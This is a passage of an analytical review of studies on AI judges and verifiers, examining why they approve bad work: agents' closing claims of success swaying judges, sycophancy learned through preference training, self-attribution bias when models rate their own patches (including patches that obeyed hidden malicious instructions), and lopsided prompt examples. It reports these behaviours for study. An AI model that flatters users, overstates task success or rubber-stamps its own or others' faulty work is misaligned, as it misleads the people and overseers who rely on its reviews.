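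Sun and colleagues suspect that the judges rely too much on the agent's account. When they removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the input, average accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness in its output. The judges clearly depend on the agent's text, but this text also contains a lot of genuine evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that false claims of success cause the false approvals. A more direct test would remove only the agent's closing claim and check whether the judges then approve fewer failed runs.

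Judges also lean toward approval outside this dataset. On OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks, 88% of the errors from eight judges were false approvals. The false approval rate rose from 20% to 37% on runs longer than 16 steps. These figures may overstate the judges' leniency because the automatic checks used as the answer key are sometimes wrong.

### Answers to maths problems

Developers often train models on maths problems by rewarding the answers that an automatic verifier approves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in these rewards. Simple programs that compare the final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example when a model writes 0.5 and the key has 1/2. Language models used as verifiers mostly err by approving wrong answers.

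This is not true of every model. Gupta and Joshi cite one model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, and a specialised model, Nvidia's AceMath-7B-RM, with 2.0% and 39.2%. The original papers use different denominators for the two pairs of figures, so the figures don't directly show that the first verifier is more lenient than the second.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a verifier checked 500 answers to competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. It wrongly approved 168 answers (33.6%) and wrongly rejected 81 (16.2%). These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, not the false approval and false rejection rates.

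This makes the verifier much worse than it first appears. It was right about only 251 of the 500 answers, about as many as random guessing would get. Its real error rates depend on how many of the answers were correct. If 52% were, which is what one of the study's models scored on this benchmark before training, the verifier approved 70% of the wrong answers and 69% of the right ones, so it could not tell them apart. Treating 33.6% and 16.2% as the error rates would instead give it a respectable d' of 1.4.

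The figures for AceMath-7B-RM are true error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) measured them on about 1,500 grade-school word problems, half with correct answers and half with answers in which the researchers had changed some numbers. AceMath-7B-RM approved 2.0% of the altered answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones, which gives a d' of about 2.3. It is a reward model, which returns a score, so its strictness depends partly on the cutoff for approval. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a cutoff halfway between the two groups would approve about 88% of the correct answers and 12% of the altered ones. Altered numbers may also be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes naturally, in which case AceMath-7B-RM would approve more than 2.0% of natural mistakes.

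Other reward models in the same study were less strict. A second maths model approved 21.6% of the altered answers and rejected 32.4% of the correct ones. A model that scored computer programs approved 53% of the programs with planted bugs and rejected 23.3% of the correct ones.

Two models can also have the same accuracy while making very different errors. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 checked their own answers to the MATH-500 problems, and each judged about 80% of its answers correctly. The 70-billion-parameter model approved all 385 of its correct answers and 100 of its 115 wrong ones. The 8-billion-parameter model approved 266 of its 295 correct answers and 70 of its 205 wrong ones.

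The smaller Llama was also less lenient on harder problems. It approved about a third of its wrong answers on MATH-500, but on the much harder AIME 2024 it rejected all 30 of its answers, including the only correct one. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that a verifier working without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter.

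### What seems to go with leniency

The next table compares the three kinds of work and the test on programs. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards approval. The calculation for the typical judge of code feedback uses exactly 96% and 75%. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters has no d' or c, because it approved every correct answer.

| Work | Reviewer | Share that is good | Approved, good work | Approved, bad work | d' | c |
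|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code feedback | Typical judge | 92% | 96% | 75% | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| Code feedback | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 84% | 47% | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Agents' runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 91% | 11% | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Agents' runs | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 73% | 8% | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| Own maths answers | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 77% | 100% | 87% | – | – |
| Own maths answers | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59% | 90% | 34% | 1.7 | −0.4 |
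| Maths answers | AceMath-7B-RM | 50% | 61% | 2% | 2.3 | +0.9 |
| Programs | RM-Mistral-7B | 50% | 77% | 53% | 0.7 | −0.4 |

False approval rates depend on the model. *OSReward* gave 27 judges the same recordings and prompt, and their rates ranged from 7.8% to 53.7%. Newer commercial models were often less lenient than older ones. For example, GPT-4o approved 31% of the failed runs and GPT-5.5 approved 12%. But cost may lead users to choose more lenient models. Judging the whole set once cost about $45 with GPT-5.5 and $2 with Gemini 3 Flash, which approved 20% of the failed runs.

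Only *OSReward* tested the newest judges in these studies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026. The newest judges of code feedback were Gemini 2.5 models, and the maths figures for named models come from small or older open models. The high false approval rates for code feedback and maths answers may therefore not apply to current models.

The same model's approval rate can also vary with the task. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were judges in both the code-feedback study and *OSReward*. They approved 31% and 26% of the failed runs in *OSReward*, respectively, but each must have approved at least 46.5% of the invalid code feedback, because that was the lowest rate in the study, set by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two tasks differ in several ways, so it's hard to tell which difference is responsible.

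Models may approve bad work more often when it closely resembles good work. GPT-4o wrongly approved 31% of all failed runs but 83% of the hard ones, with the same prompt and the same kind of evidence. This comparison is a little circular, because Sun and colleagues chose the hard set partly for being deceptive. But Gupta and Joshi describe the same effect in maths, where a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models and only 17% of those from stronger ones.

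Open-ended criteria may also encourage approval. Many different comments on a student's program can be valid, so a judge has no single correct answer to check them against. *OSReward* also asked its judges to rate how well the agent's actions in successful runs had kept to the user's intent, and most gave the top rating almost regardless of the run. On a measure where giving every run the same rating scores 50%, the best of the strong judges, GPT-5.5, scored only 58.7%. But firm criteria don't prevent leniency. Cai and colleagues' verifier approved a large share of wrong answers to maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong.

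The evidence on how missing information affects reviewers is mixed. The judges of code feedback had no independently corrected program, and the judges of agents couldn't inspect the computer's final state. Both groups were mostly lenient. But in the restaurant audits by Chen and colleagues, models whose review excerpts didn't name the restaurant leaned towards rejection. These studies don't establish what determines whether a reviewer treats missing evidence as a reason to trust the work or to reject it.

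The two highest false approval rates in the table, 87% for the larger Llama and 75% for the typical judge of code feedback, come from sets in which fewer than a quarter of the items were bad. A likely explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes and the ones they do make are harder to spot. Consistent with this, the larger Llama solved more of the problems than the smaller one and approved a much larger share of its own wrong answers. The rarity of bad items is probably not itself the cause, since a judge that sees one submission at a time has no information about how much of the batch is bad.

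## Why models may lean towards approval

Error rates measure how lenient a reviewer is without explaining the cause. The values that Verma and Landrum measured explain little, because the strict and lenient models they tested had the same value profile. Researchers have better evidence on four other possible causes: training that rewards agreement, the difficulty of finding faults, a bias towards the model's own work, and lopsided examples in the prompt. Several of these could affect the same reviewer, and none explains all the leniency in the earlier studies.

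### Training that rewards agreement

Developers usually train a language model on human preferences after it has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training can make the language model sycophantic, so that it agrees even with false claims. A sycophantic reviewer might approve work on the assumption that the user wants it approved.

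In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, sometimes adding that the user liked, disliked or had written the text. Comments on the same text were more positive when the user liked or had written it and more negative when the user disliked it. They also analysed 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected for preference training. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

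More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how much each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

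Training can amplify a weak preference, however. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a question where the user holds a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with it before preference training. For a small amount of training, their result comes to:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

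Here β is the strength of the training. Agreement rises if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than corrections, and falls if it scores them lower. Because of the p(1 − p) term, training has the most effect on a model that was undecided. The term equals 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.05 when p is 95%. If the same holds for reviews, preference training would mostly change verdicts on borderline work.

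Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. For each question, they had the models score 64 answers that agreed with a false belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the false belief rose on the questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. So preference training can also teach a model to correct people.

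None of these experiments measures false approvals by a reviewer. A direct test would have the same model review the same good and bad work before and after preference training. It would also need to separate agreement with the user from approval of the work, since a review prompt often doesn't say what the user thinks. Sycophancy could also lead a reviewer to reject good work when the user sounds doubtful. When a user challenged its correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", an early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

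Evidence from English-language questions goes against a simpler explanation, that models tend to say yes whatever the question. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence and have documented it in people for decades. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models with questions about legal texts and found that in English they leaned towards no. GPT-4o chose the first of two options 2,129 times out of 3,394, but when asked whether the first option was true, yes or no, it said yes only 1,249 times. The other four models shifted the same way.

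Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts seem to fit a tendency to disagree with the statement better. All five models answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" less often than their original choices implied. For GPT-4o, the count was 1,476 instead of 2,129. Part of the shift could also come from the two-option version, if models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

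On either reading, a reviewer asked whether a piece of work is correct should lean towards rejection, so a general habit of saying yes looks like a poor explanation for rubber-stamping. However, the test covered only legal texts and one-word answers, and the German and Polish results showed no clear pattern, so acquiescence may still occur in other reviews.

### Faults are harder to find than merits

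A reviewer needs to find a fault in a piece of work to have a good reason to reject it, but can approve it without finding anything in particular. Fluent work also offers many reasons to approve. A reviewer that misses an error will therefore tend to approve the work, even if it has no inclination to please anyone.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure a judgement error, as distinct from a judgement bias. A judge makes an error when it misjudges the quality of an answer, for example by accepting 7 as the square root of 36. It shows a bias when it prefers a wrong answer because that answer is longer, more confident or better formatted.

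The best evidence that missed faults matter comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models solved problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then checked one another's answers. As in the maths results that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch, and right answers were easier to recognise on easy problems. But a problem's difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the checkers caught.

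Before any checking, Gemma2-27B, an open model from Google, solved more problems than the smaller Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong, the gap shrank by 75.7%. This pattern fits a reviewer that rejects the mistakes it detects and approves the rest. A fixed habit of approving regardless of content wouldn't produce it.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find errors in reasoning about images. Omissions were the hardest type for all six, and the models noticed them inconsistently across repeated attempts. A missing step leaves no false statement to object to. This may partly explain why judges of AI agents so often accept unfinished tasks.

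A reviewer may approve faulty work because it missed the fault, or because it noticed the fault and approved the work anyway. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the errors of its three best small judges were approvals of wrong answers, and described this as consistent with a "default accept" bias. But judges that missed many faults would produce the same figure, so counting errors can't show whether a judge noticed the faults it approved.

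A fact-checking experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) comes closer to separating them. It gave models claims with evidence and let them answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four judges picked a side between 21.3% and 48.0% of the time, even though the prompt forbade it and included three examples of the "conflicting" verdict.

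Xu then asked the judges in a new conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of the four judges passed the validity checks for this test. Those two reported a conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier wrongly picked a side. On claims where picking a side had been correct, they reported a conflict less than 12% of the time, so they weren't just answering yes by default.

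These judges could often recognise a problem that their verdicts didn't reflect, but this doesn't prove that they were reluctant to report it. The second question pointed directly to the conflict, so it may have helped them notice something they had missed the first time. Also, a judge that picked a side didn't necessarily approve the claim, since it may have decided that the evidence refuted it.

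*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested whether models contain information about which answer is better that their verdicts don't reflect. The verdicts of 50 open models agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time on pairs where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), to predict the human labels. The probe reached 84.6% agreement. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, it still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

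The models therefore contained information about which answer was better that their verdicts didn't reflect. But on two tasks where the judge scored a single answer against a rubric, the probe did no better than the judge's own score. Each of those tasks had only 80 human scores, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. Reviewers that approve or reject usually see one item at a time, and for that format there is only weak evidence that the models contain information about the faults they miss. Mukherjee and Sitaram also caution that finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model used it to reach its verdict.

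### A model's own work

A reviewer may also be lenient because it wrote the work. Earlier studies found that models prefer their own text when they choose between alternatives. One explanation is that models tend to give higher scores to text they would have been likely to write themselves. A strong model's preference for its own answers may be justified if they are better than the alternatives.

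Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoid this problem by keeping the work the same and changing only where it appears. They tested ten models, mostly on computer code. In the baseline, the model sees a patch (a proposed change to a program) in the user's message in a new conversation. In the self-attributed version, the patch appears as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asks the model to rate it. In a third version, the model writes and rates the patch in a single reply.

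In one test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the program's files and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. Self-attribution made a model five times more likely to approve such a patch in one setting.

On ordinary coding problems, where automatic tests showed which patches worked, self-attribution made the model's ratings worse at separating working patches from failing ones. The AUC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Assuming normal distributions with equal variance, these correspond to d' values of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so a lower threshold for approval does not fully explain the change.

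Simply labelling the work as the model's own had no such effect. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed a patch to the model, another model or nobody in particular. Position in the conversation wasn't enough either, as the AUC stayed at 0.99 when patches in the position of the model's own work came from another model. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the work and the conversation presented it as the model's own. Giving the model more room to reason brought no consistent improvement.

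These experiments used short conversations with simple prompts, and they don't show what in the model causes the bias. The result matters most for organisations whose coding agents review their own code, mainly when they do so in the conversation where they wrote it. It can't explain why models overrate research papers written by people, or why code-feedback judges are lenient towards other models' feedback.

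### Examples that teach approval

Language models tend to favor the labels that appear most often in the examples they are given. If most of the examples in a review prompt end in approval, the model may be more likely to approve the work it reviews. Designers could easily create this imbalance by accident, because they often choose good work to illustrate a task.

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested how worked examples in a judge's prompt affect its verdicts. The judge, a small open model called Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer to a question about a video with the correct answer and replied Yes or No. The researchers put four worked examples in its prompt and varied how many ended in Yes, while keeping the answers under review the same. Two people labelled 200 of these answers from each of two datasets, and another model settled their disagreements.

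The table gives the results for one dataset, NExT-QA, where human labelers accepted 56.5% of the answers. The last four columns are calculated from the error counts that Ahmad and colleagues report.

| Examples in the prompt | Approval rate | Approved, good answers | Approved, bad answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 73% | 38% | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 63% | 46% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
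| 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 68% | 38% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 94% | 76% | 0.8 | −1.1 |

With three Yes examples, the approval rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on one dataset and 19.5 points above it on the other. Nearly all of this is a change in the approval threshold, because sensitivity (d') stayed within the range seen with the other example sets. With three No examples, the approval rate stayed within two points of the human rate on both datasets.

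Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards approval, so Yes examples added to the lean while No examples only cancelled it. They didn't record the internal probabilities needed to test this. Their results give it little support, because with balanced examples the judge approved slightly fewer answers than the human labellers did in three of the four cases.

The asymmetry was also measured with only one set of examples for each direction. The set with three Yes examples contained a different mix of question types, which could explain some of the jump. In a separate test with only one example, approval rates were 5 to 7 points higher on average with a Yes example than with a No example. But the rates varied by as much as 18 points depending on which example was used, so that test adds little evidence. The experiment shows that examples can greatly increase approval in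 one small model. It doesn't rule out teaching rejection the same way, and it doesn't explain why a reviewer with no examples in its prompt would be lenient.

### What happens inside a biased judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant cues change a judge's scores and activations. They added notes to answers without changing the content, for example that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful. Across seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points out of 10, while favourable ones raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24. Some favourable cues lowered scores. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave lower scores on all nine sets of questions when a note said that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful.

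They then examined the activations of three smaller open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. Each type of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction. When the researchers added this shift to the activations for an unaltered answer, the judge scored the answer as if it carried the cue. Subtracting the shift from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the effect depended on the shift's direction, not just its size.

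The activations also helped predict when a cue would lower a score. A simple predictor based on these directions reached an AUC of 0.82 on three sets of questions that were not used to fit it, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

This is good evidence that irrelevant cues affect scores through identifiable patterns inside the model, but it is not evidence of an internal preference for approval. The experiments located directions for particular cues, and those cues mostly made the judges harsher.

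### Which causes a change of wording could reach

Stricter wording could plausibly counteract sycophancy, because a sycophantic model responds to what the user seems to want, and an order to be tough suggests that the user wants criticism. But the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested became more negative about the same text when the user disliked it, whatever its quality. Strict wording that works in this way would raise the threshold for approval without making the reviewer better at telling good work from bad.

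Lopsided examples are part of the prompt, so a designer can balance them. It is less clear whether a harsh instruction would cancel their effect if they were left in place, because Ahmad and colleagues varied only the examples. Self-attribution looks harder to reduce by rewording the prompt, because statements about who wrote the work barely changed the ratings, while the work's place in the conversation changed them a lot.

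Model judges also seem to keep responding to irrelevant cues when the prompt is strict. Xu and colleagues found that a strict scoring prompt lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5, but the judges still penalised unfavourable cues much more than they rewarded favourable ones.

Whether changing the prompt helps a reviewer catch faults it missed depends on why it missed them. An instruction can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, so a reviewer that can't follow a proof won't find the flaw in it, however strict the prompt. But wording can direct the reviewer's attention to evidence it is able to use, as Xu's question about conflicting evidence may have done.

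*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a test in which four judges used documents' texts and a separate record to check whether the documents were up to date. When the record had gaps, the judges missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. Describing the gap in different words didn't help any of them. Warning them that the record was incomplete, or giving it less authority, restored most or all of the lost catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5, and seven of eight for Claude. But these three judges' false alarms also rose back to about the same level as with the texts alone. The fourth judge, Gemma, never caught more than 5 of the 24 faults.

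## What happens when the reviewer is told to be harsh

Two review prompts can differ in wording, the standard the reviewer is told to apply, or the attitude it is told to take. These differences should affect verdicts differently, so the effect of a harsh instruction is hard to interpret without knowing what else in the prompt changed.

Rewording a reviewer's prompt should leave its verdicts the same, but changing the standard for good work should change some of them. For example, a privacy policy might forbid all sharing of user data without permission, or only sharing that causes significant harm. Switching from the first version to the second should change some verdicts, nearly all of them from violation to no violation.

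An instruction to be harsh is hard to assess because it's unclear what effect it should have. It could mean "read more carefully", which might help the reviewer tell good work from bad, or "approve less", which only raises the threshold for approval. A reviewer could also take it as a hint that bad work is common or that wrong approvals are harmful, either of which would justify a higher threshold.

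Real prompts often mix these changes. *SLMJury* tests small judges with several personas, which are descriptions of a role placed before the review prompt. The strict persona sets an attitude by describing the judge as "a highly critical academic reviewer". It also changes the standard by telling the judge to penalise vagueness and missing steps, and it adds a rule for doubtful cases, "If uncertain, lower the score." The lenient persona is a supportive teacher who gives partial credit and rewards effort. If scores differ between the two, tone may explain little of the difference.

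### A tough reviewer on the same papers

Zhu and colleagues, who found that GPT-5-mini would pass 95.8% of rejected ICLR papers, also compared three versions of their prompt on the same 991 ICLR papers. The standard version supplied a reference paper for each possible score, and another version left them out. The harsh version told the model to review as "the most critical reviewer on a top-tier program committee" and to assume that most submissions are "mediocre or flawed" unless they clearly show exceptional novelty, rigour and impact.

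Only the first part of the harsh instruction is purely about attitude. The assumption about most submissions is a claim about the base rate, and the demand for exceptional work sets a stricter standard.

The table shows the scores that GPT-5-mini gave. The last four rows are calculated from the first four.

| | Without reference papers | With reference papers | Tough evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
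| Score of 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Score of 5 | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| Score of 6 | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| Score of 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |
| Mean score | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| At or above 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |
| At or above 6 | 97% | 82% | 80% |
| At or above 5 | 99% | 97% | 93% |

The tough prompt lowered the mean score by about 1.5 points compared with the prompt without reference papers. This brought it close to 5.70, the human average across the study's ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Going by the mean alone, the tough prompt seems to have corrected the inflation.

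Telling the reviewer to be harsh reduced approvals much less at low cutoffs than at high ones. With a cutoff of 8, the number of approved papers fell from about 654 to 69. With a cutoff of 6, described in the prompt as marginally above the acceptance threshold, it fell only from about 961 to 793. With the cutoff of 5 that produced the 95.8% figure, it fell from about 981 to 922. The mean dropped so much because many scores went from 8 to 6, but those papers are still approved at a cutoff of 5 or 6.

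Giving the model reference papers lowered approvals nearly as much as the tough prompt did. At a cutoff of 6, the model approved 82% of papers when given the references and 80% when told to be a tough evaluator. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the tough prompt also included the references. The harsh wording lowered the approval rate by only two percentage points if it did, and by 17 if it didn't.

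The study also doesn't report the tough evaluator's scores separately for accepted and rejected papers, so we can't tell whether the model marked down the right ones. The conference had accepted 491 of the 991 papers and rejected 500. The tough evaluator's 793 approvals at a cutoff of 6 must therefore include at least 302 of the rejected papers and could include all 500, which puts its false approval rate between 60% and 100%.

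Harshness also made the scores less informative in one respect. The tough evaluator gave 73% of papers a 6, so two randomly chosen papers would have the same score about 56% of the time, compared with 38% under the standard prompt. Even if it never scored a rejected paper above an accepted one, its AUC could not exceed about 0.74, because so many accepted and rejected papers would be tied. The standard prompt's scores are spread widely enough to allow an AUC of nearly 1, although nothing suggests the model came close to that.

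The ties matter when choosing a cutoff. About half of the papers in this sample were accepted, and a cutoff of 8 under the standard prompt also approves half. No cutoff does this for the tough evaluator, because raising it from 6 to 8 drops the approval rate straight from 80% to 7%.

### Detailed rules and the mix of errors

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested more detailed instructions rather than harsher ones. It used 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten models judged whether each of these answers was correct, given the verified answer. Each model used a minimal, a short and a long prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs and 36,000 verdicts.

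The long prompt sets a stricter standard than the short one, though its tone isn't hostile. The judge must check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and must mark the whole response false if it contains a single critical error. The long prompt also has more worked examples, and Ahmad and colleagues found that examples alone can shift a judge's threshold.

Accuracy hardly changed, at 96.6% with the minimal prompt, 96.8% with the short one and 96.0% with the long one. But leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are false approvals, fell from 81.3% to 73.3% and then to 52.4%. Leniency isn't the false approval rate, and it can fall either because the judge approves fewer wrong answers or because it rejects more right ones.

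Both happened, but the second mattered more. The table shows the errors behind the leniency figures, calculated from each judge's total errors and leniency. Each model gave 1,200 verdicts with each prompt.

| Judge | False approvals, minimal prompt | False approvals, long prompt | False rejections, minimal prompt | False rejections, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |
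| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 10 |

Across the ten models, false approvals fell by about a quarter while false rejections tripled. If false rejections had stayed at 76, leniency would have fallen only to about 77%.

Leniency can be a misleading measure. GPT-5.6 Terra's leniency dropped from 71% to 28%, yet it approved the same number of wrong answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency was about 97% with both prompts, but it approved 13 fewer wrong answers with the long one.

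The paper doesn't report how many of the 600 answers were correct, so d' can only be estimated. If half were correct, the pooled d' would fall from about 3.8 to 3.5, and c would rise from about −0.3 to 0. Assuming 30% or 70% gives about the same changes. So the long prompt made the judges stricter on average, with no sign that it made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The apparent drop in discernment may not be real, because the answer key partly came from the judges themselves. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed, and labelled only the remaining 47 items by hand. All the designs agreed on 429 items, so every judge was automatically scored as right on those, which helps to explain why accuracy stayed so high.

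This key also puts the long prompt at a disadvantage. About 125 of the 150 extra false rejections came from items where nearly all, but not all, of the designs agreed. If the long prompt led a judge to reject an answer with a correct result but faulty reasoning, and most other designs accepted it, the rejection counted as an error, even though it may have been right under the standard the judge had been given.

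On the 47 items labelled by hand, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.3% with the long prompt. False approvals fell from 297 to 229, and false rejections rose from 62 to 87. But at least 30 of the 47 answers must have been wrong, because Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly approved about 30 of them in an average run. With so many wrong answers, a stricter threshold alone could explain the gain. If 32 of the answers were wrong, for example, d' would be about 0.9 with either prompt.

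Some models did seem to benefit. Six of the ten made fewer total errors with the long prompt than with the minimal one. Claude Sonnet 5 made fewer errors of both kinds, and Gemini 3.7 Flash made fewer false approvals without any more false rejections. The differences are small, and the same items appear twice in each count, so they are weak evidence of better discernment. But they count against the idea that stricter instructions always trade false approvals for false rejections.

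The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Averaged over all the prompts, leniency ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two designs that differed only in their model had leniency rates 23.2 points apart on average, compared with 18.1 points for designs that differed only in their prompt. Reasoning effort made a difference of just 2.3 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff mention the possibility that Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency is related to the answers coming from another Gemini model.

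### Strict and lenient safety policies

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports a much larger shift in verdicts among safety judges, models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a written policy. The study tested four small commercial models and a larger one, GPT-5.6-sol. A verdict of "safe" is equivalent to approval.

They wrote a strict and a lenient policy that covered the same six kinds of violation. Under the strict policy, sharing any user data was unsafe unless the user had authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it was unsafe if the agent had clear evidence that the user hadn't authorised the recipient, or if the sharing caused significant harm. In borderline cases, they instructed the judge to choose "unsafe" under the strict policy and to lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

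Each of the five models judged the same 200 records under a strict policy and a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of a model's verdicts changed, depending on the model. Of the 516 changes in total, 515 went from unsafe under the strict policy to safe under the lenient one, which shows that model reviewers can follow a change of standard.

It's less clear that the models changed the right verdicts. The records came from ASSEBench, where each record has two human labels, one given under a strict protocol and one under a lenient one. The two labels matched for 150 of the 200 records. If the models had responded to strictness as the human labelers did, they would have changed their verdicts on only the other 50.

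The four small models changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on the 150 records where the human labels matched. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 47 of its verdicts (31%) on these records and 17 (34%) on the 50 records where the human labels differed. So its changes were only slightly more common where people also thought the standard mattered.

This doesn't prove that the models overreacted, because the human annotators followed ASSEBench's own protocols and not these two policies, which may have been further apart. But the fact that nearly all the changes went in the same direction isn't evidence of good judgement either. A judge that lowered its threshold for every record, regardless of which cases the new policy affected, would produce the same pattern.

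Weng and colleagues also tested smaller changes to a base policy. They compared how often these changes altered a judge's verdict with how often the verdict changed when the identical prompt was rerun. For the paraphrases, three annotators had to agree that each one kept the original meaning, including the exceptions and the treatment of uncertain cases. Another version replaced "must not" with "should avoid". The two middle columns of the table show how many more verdicts changed than in a rerun, and a negative figure means that fewer changed.

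| Judge | Changed in a rerun | Extra changes, paraphrase | Extra changes, "should avoid" | Changed, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 4.9 points | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.1 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 1.2 points | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 1.0 points | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | −2.5 points | 70.5% |

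Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but their numbers don't seem to support this. Beyond the changes expected in a rerun, switching from strict to lenient changed 31% to 66% of verdicts, while paraphrases changed at most 7.6%. The better-supported criticism is that paraphrases should have no effect, and they had a measurable one on three of the four small models.

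Softening the verb to "should avoid" changed about as many verdicts as a paraphrase did, even though people make this sort of edit when they want a gentler policy. This suggests that tone alone has little effect. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one also changed the evidence needed for a violation and the rule for doubtful cases. Those rules probably account for most of the switch's effect, though the experiment didn't test them separately, and the softened version started from the base policy instead of the strict one.

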